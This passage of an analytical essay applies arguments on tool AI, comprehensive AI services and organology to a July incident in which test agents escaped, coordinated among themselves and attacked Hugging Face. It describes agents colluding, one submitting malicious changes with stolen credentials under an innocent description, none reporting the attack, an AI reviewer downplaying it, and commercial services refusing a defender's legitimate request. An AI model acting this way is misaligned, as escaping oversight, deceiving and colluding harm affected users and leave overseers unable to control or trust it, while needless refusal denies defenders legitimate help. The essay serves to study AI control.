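They also agree with the safety community that action is urgent, but differ in prioritizing control for additional spending, because companies have neglected it even where techniques exist. They think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and want policymakers to make this clear. They suggest standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a main way to "pace the frontier", as Dario Amodei had called on the industry to do.

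They disagree most sharply with the safety community about what an escaped agent implies. They think safety researchers treat an escape as catastrophic in itself, on the assumption that an endless list of dangers will follow. They would rather identify each danger and defend against it. Cyberattacks are urgent because agents can carry them out without human help, and large groups of agents may soon shift the balance towards attackers. Biological weapons and military AI need their own defences. This advice is sound for known dangers, but it helps less when a capable agent finds a route nobody had listed. In July, the danger came through an ordinary software store.

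In the last part of their essay, they describe how their views on safety have changed and admit three errors. Their 2025 essay had paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers are building and testing a model, before wide release. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Finally, they had underplayed the unevenness of AI's abilities across fields, which they call jaggedness, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a field such as cybersecurity.

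With the first admission, Kapoor and Narayanan give up the possible defence that agents with access to other people's computers already count as deployed. The second matters most for their argument as a whole. They had relied partly on business incentives to keep people in control, but one of the richest AI companies did not take precautions they consider basic, even in a field it regarded as dangerous. This weakens their forecast that companies will control AI, though it lends some support to their advice that companies should.

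The case does little to weaken the view that control is possible without alignment, because OpenAI had not seriously tried such control. For the same reason, it can't resolve the AI Futures Project's doubt about controlling systems more capable than their guards. Kapoor and Narayanan call themselves only "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace.

They argue that other claims have held up, above all what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' misbehaviour became public while it was still far from causing serious harm and the agents were bad at hiding it. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was fairly small, and they credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies. If dangers grow gradually and visibly, society has time to respond.

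The evidence for this is mixed. The agents rarely tried to hide from people and were easy to catch, so these incidents show little about agents that would try to hide. The wiki messages went on for about two months, and Congress asked about similar cases but did not get an answer. It helps that the danger grows gradually only if the people who see it early report it.

One detail from Hugging Face supports their preference for widely available models. When its staff tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI services refused to help because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open model on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. It added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

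### Tool AI: the case as a warning and a test

The interpretation below applies older arguments by Karnofsky, Drexler and Stiegler to the case and does not report anything they have said about it.

The July agents carried out their own commands, so they were not tools in Karnofsky's sense, and the case does not count against his claim that tools are safer. A tool version of the research model would have displayed a proposed attack on Hugging Face, and a person would have had to carry it out. The case is evidence against his 2012 expectation that advanced AI would be a tool by default, which he had already weakened by 2016. Reviewing every action was also impractical in this test, because tens of thousands of agents, some running for days, issued more commands than any staff could have read.

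The investigation afterwards is a more interesting test of tool AI. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The AI reviewers ran programs and managed assistants, but their job was to advise. They wrote reports, and people drew the conclusions. The reports came to well over a thousand pages, were hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings. For example, one agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious changes under an innocent description. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and a further AI review suggested that the other agents' approval made the behaviour less worrying.

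Yudkowsky and Armstrong had warned that a person who relies on a summary depends on whoever decides what to leave out. In this case the investigators found no specific instance of the reviewer lying, though they could not rule it out, and the model used as the reviewer had also supplied about 5 per cent of the attackers. Even without lying, a reviewer can give misleading advice through poor judgement. Karnofsky's proposal lets people keep the power to act, but it includes no way for them to check advice about events whose records are too long for them to read.

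### Comprehensive AI services: bounded tasks, unbounded cooperation

Each July agent looked like one of Drexler's services, with a task, a budget and an end. But the agents also divided the work among themselves, appointed coordinators and made rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans, although nobody had assigned them to do this. The most active coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was running, and in a sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point worked on tasks that came down from it. The group was still some way from being a single agent. Its members argued, duplicated work and sometimes fell into conflict, and the most active coordinator neither started nor led the attack.

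Drexler had conceded that services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, so the case is compatible with his model. But it is evidence against the more testable version of the model, in which tasks keep real limits. Limiting each agent's budget did not limit the group, because agents close to the end of their budgets had little to lose and were the easiest to recruit for risky experiments.

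His conditions for collusion explain much of what happened. He expected a large number of participants to hinder collusion, but most of these were copies of one model, they dealt with one another repeatedly, and everyone could see the messages. Some may also have carried over a habit from training, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings.

Drexler also counted on refusals exposing a deception. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting a person, the chance that none would do so would have been 0.99^1,200, or about 1 in 170,000. None did, so either each agent's chance was far smaller or the agents were not independent, and both could be true of copies of a model with the same training. One agent recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, but told nobody. A refusal exposes a plan only when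 it comes with a report, and some agents that considered reporting wrote that it was not their task or that they saw no way to do it. A monitor whose job was to report misconduct would have had both the task and a way to report. The case therefore supports Drexler's advice to use different systems with opposed objectives more than it supports his expectation that ordinary engineering would provide them.

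### General organology: organs that organize one another

Stiegler's idea of a tertiary retention, a memory held in an object, fits the message board closely. A new agent read what earlier agents had left there and continued their work, much as Baranzoni's hominid learns from a flint that someone else chipped. But no person stood between the writer and the reader on the message board. Kwapińska understood Stiegler to hold that artificial organs organize things only through society, yet for several days in July the agents, which are artificial organs in this sense, organized one another.

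An organologist could answer that society was present throughout. People created the language the agents used, built the servers and invented vetoes. The agents' signs for "hold" and "stop" came from human teamwork. This is true, so the case can't refute the definition of AI as an organ. But the definition loses some of its usefulness, because people had no chance to influence the agents' organizing while it went on. Hui's phrase "organizing inorganic matter" describes the case better than Stiegler's "organized inorganic matter".

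Organology works well as a rule for investigators. It directs attention to the days between the outage on 4 July and the new experiments on 7 July, and to who decided that work could resume and under what pressure. These questions lay outside METR's agreement with OpenAI. An inquiry that followed Stiegler's rule would have treated the model, the software store and the company as a single subject.

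*How a French philosopher’s warnings about speed and power* applies the work of Paul Virilio, who was not an organologist, to AI systems that have escaped from tests. Virilio wrote that "to invent the sailing ship or steamer is to invent the shipwreck", and he thought that people could contain such accidents by studying them together instead of treating each as an isolated misfortune. Like Stiegler's *pharmakon*, his idea treats the harm as part of the invention itself. It implies that accidents of some kind will happen, but it would be equally true of a technology that people could always correct.

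Stiegler's concern with lost knowledge applies to the people who studied the break-in. METR's investigators wrote that they had to defer to their AI assistants "to a substantial extent" and that they could not have done the inquiry in the time available without them. Stiegler's term for this loss, proletarianization, doesn't quite fit, because no investigator had ever been able to read that much in six days. The investigators could still recognize some of the assistants' mistakes, and they judged that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.
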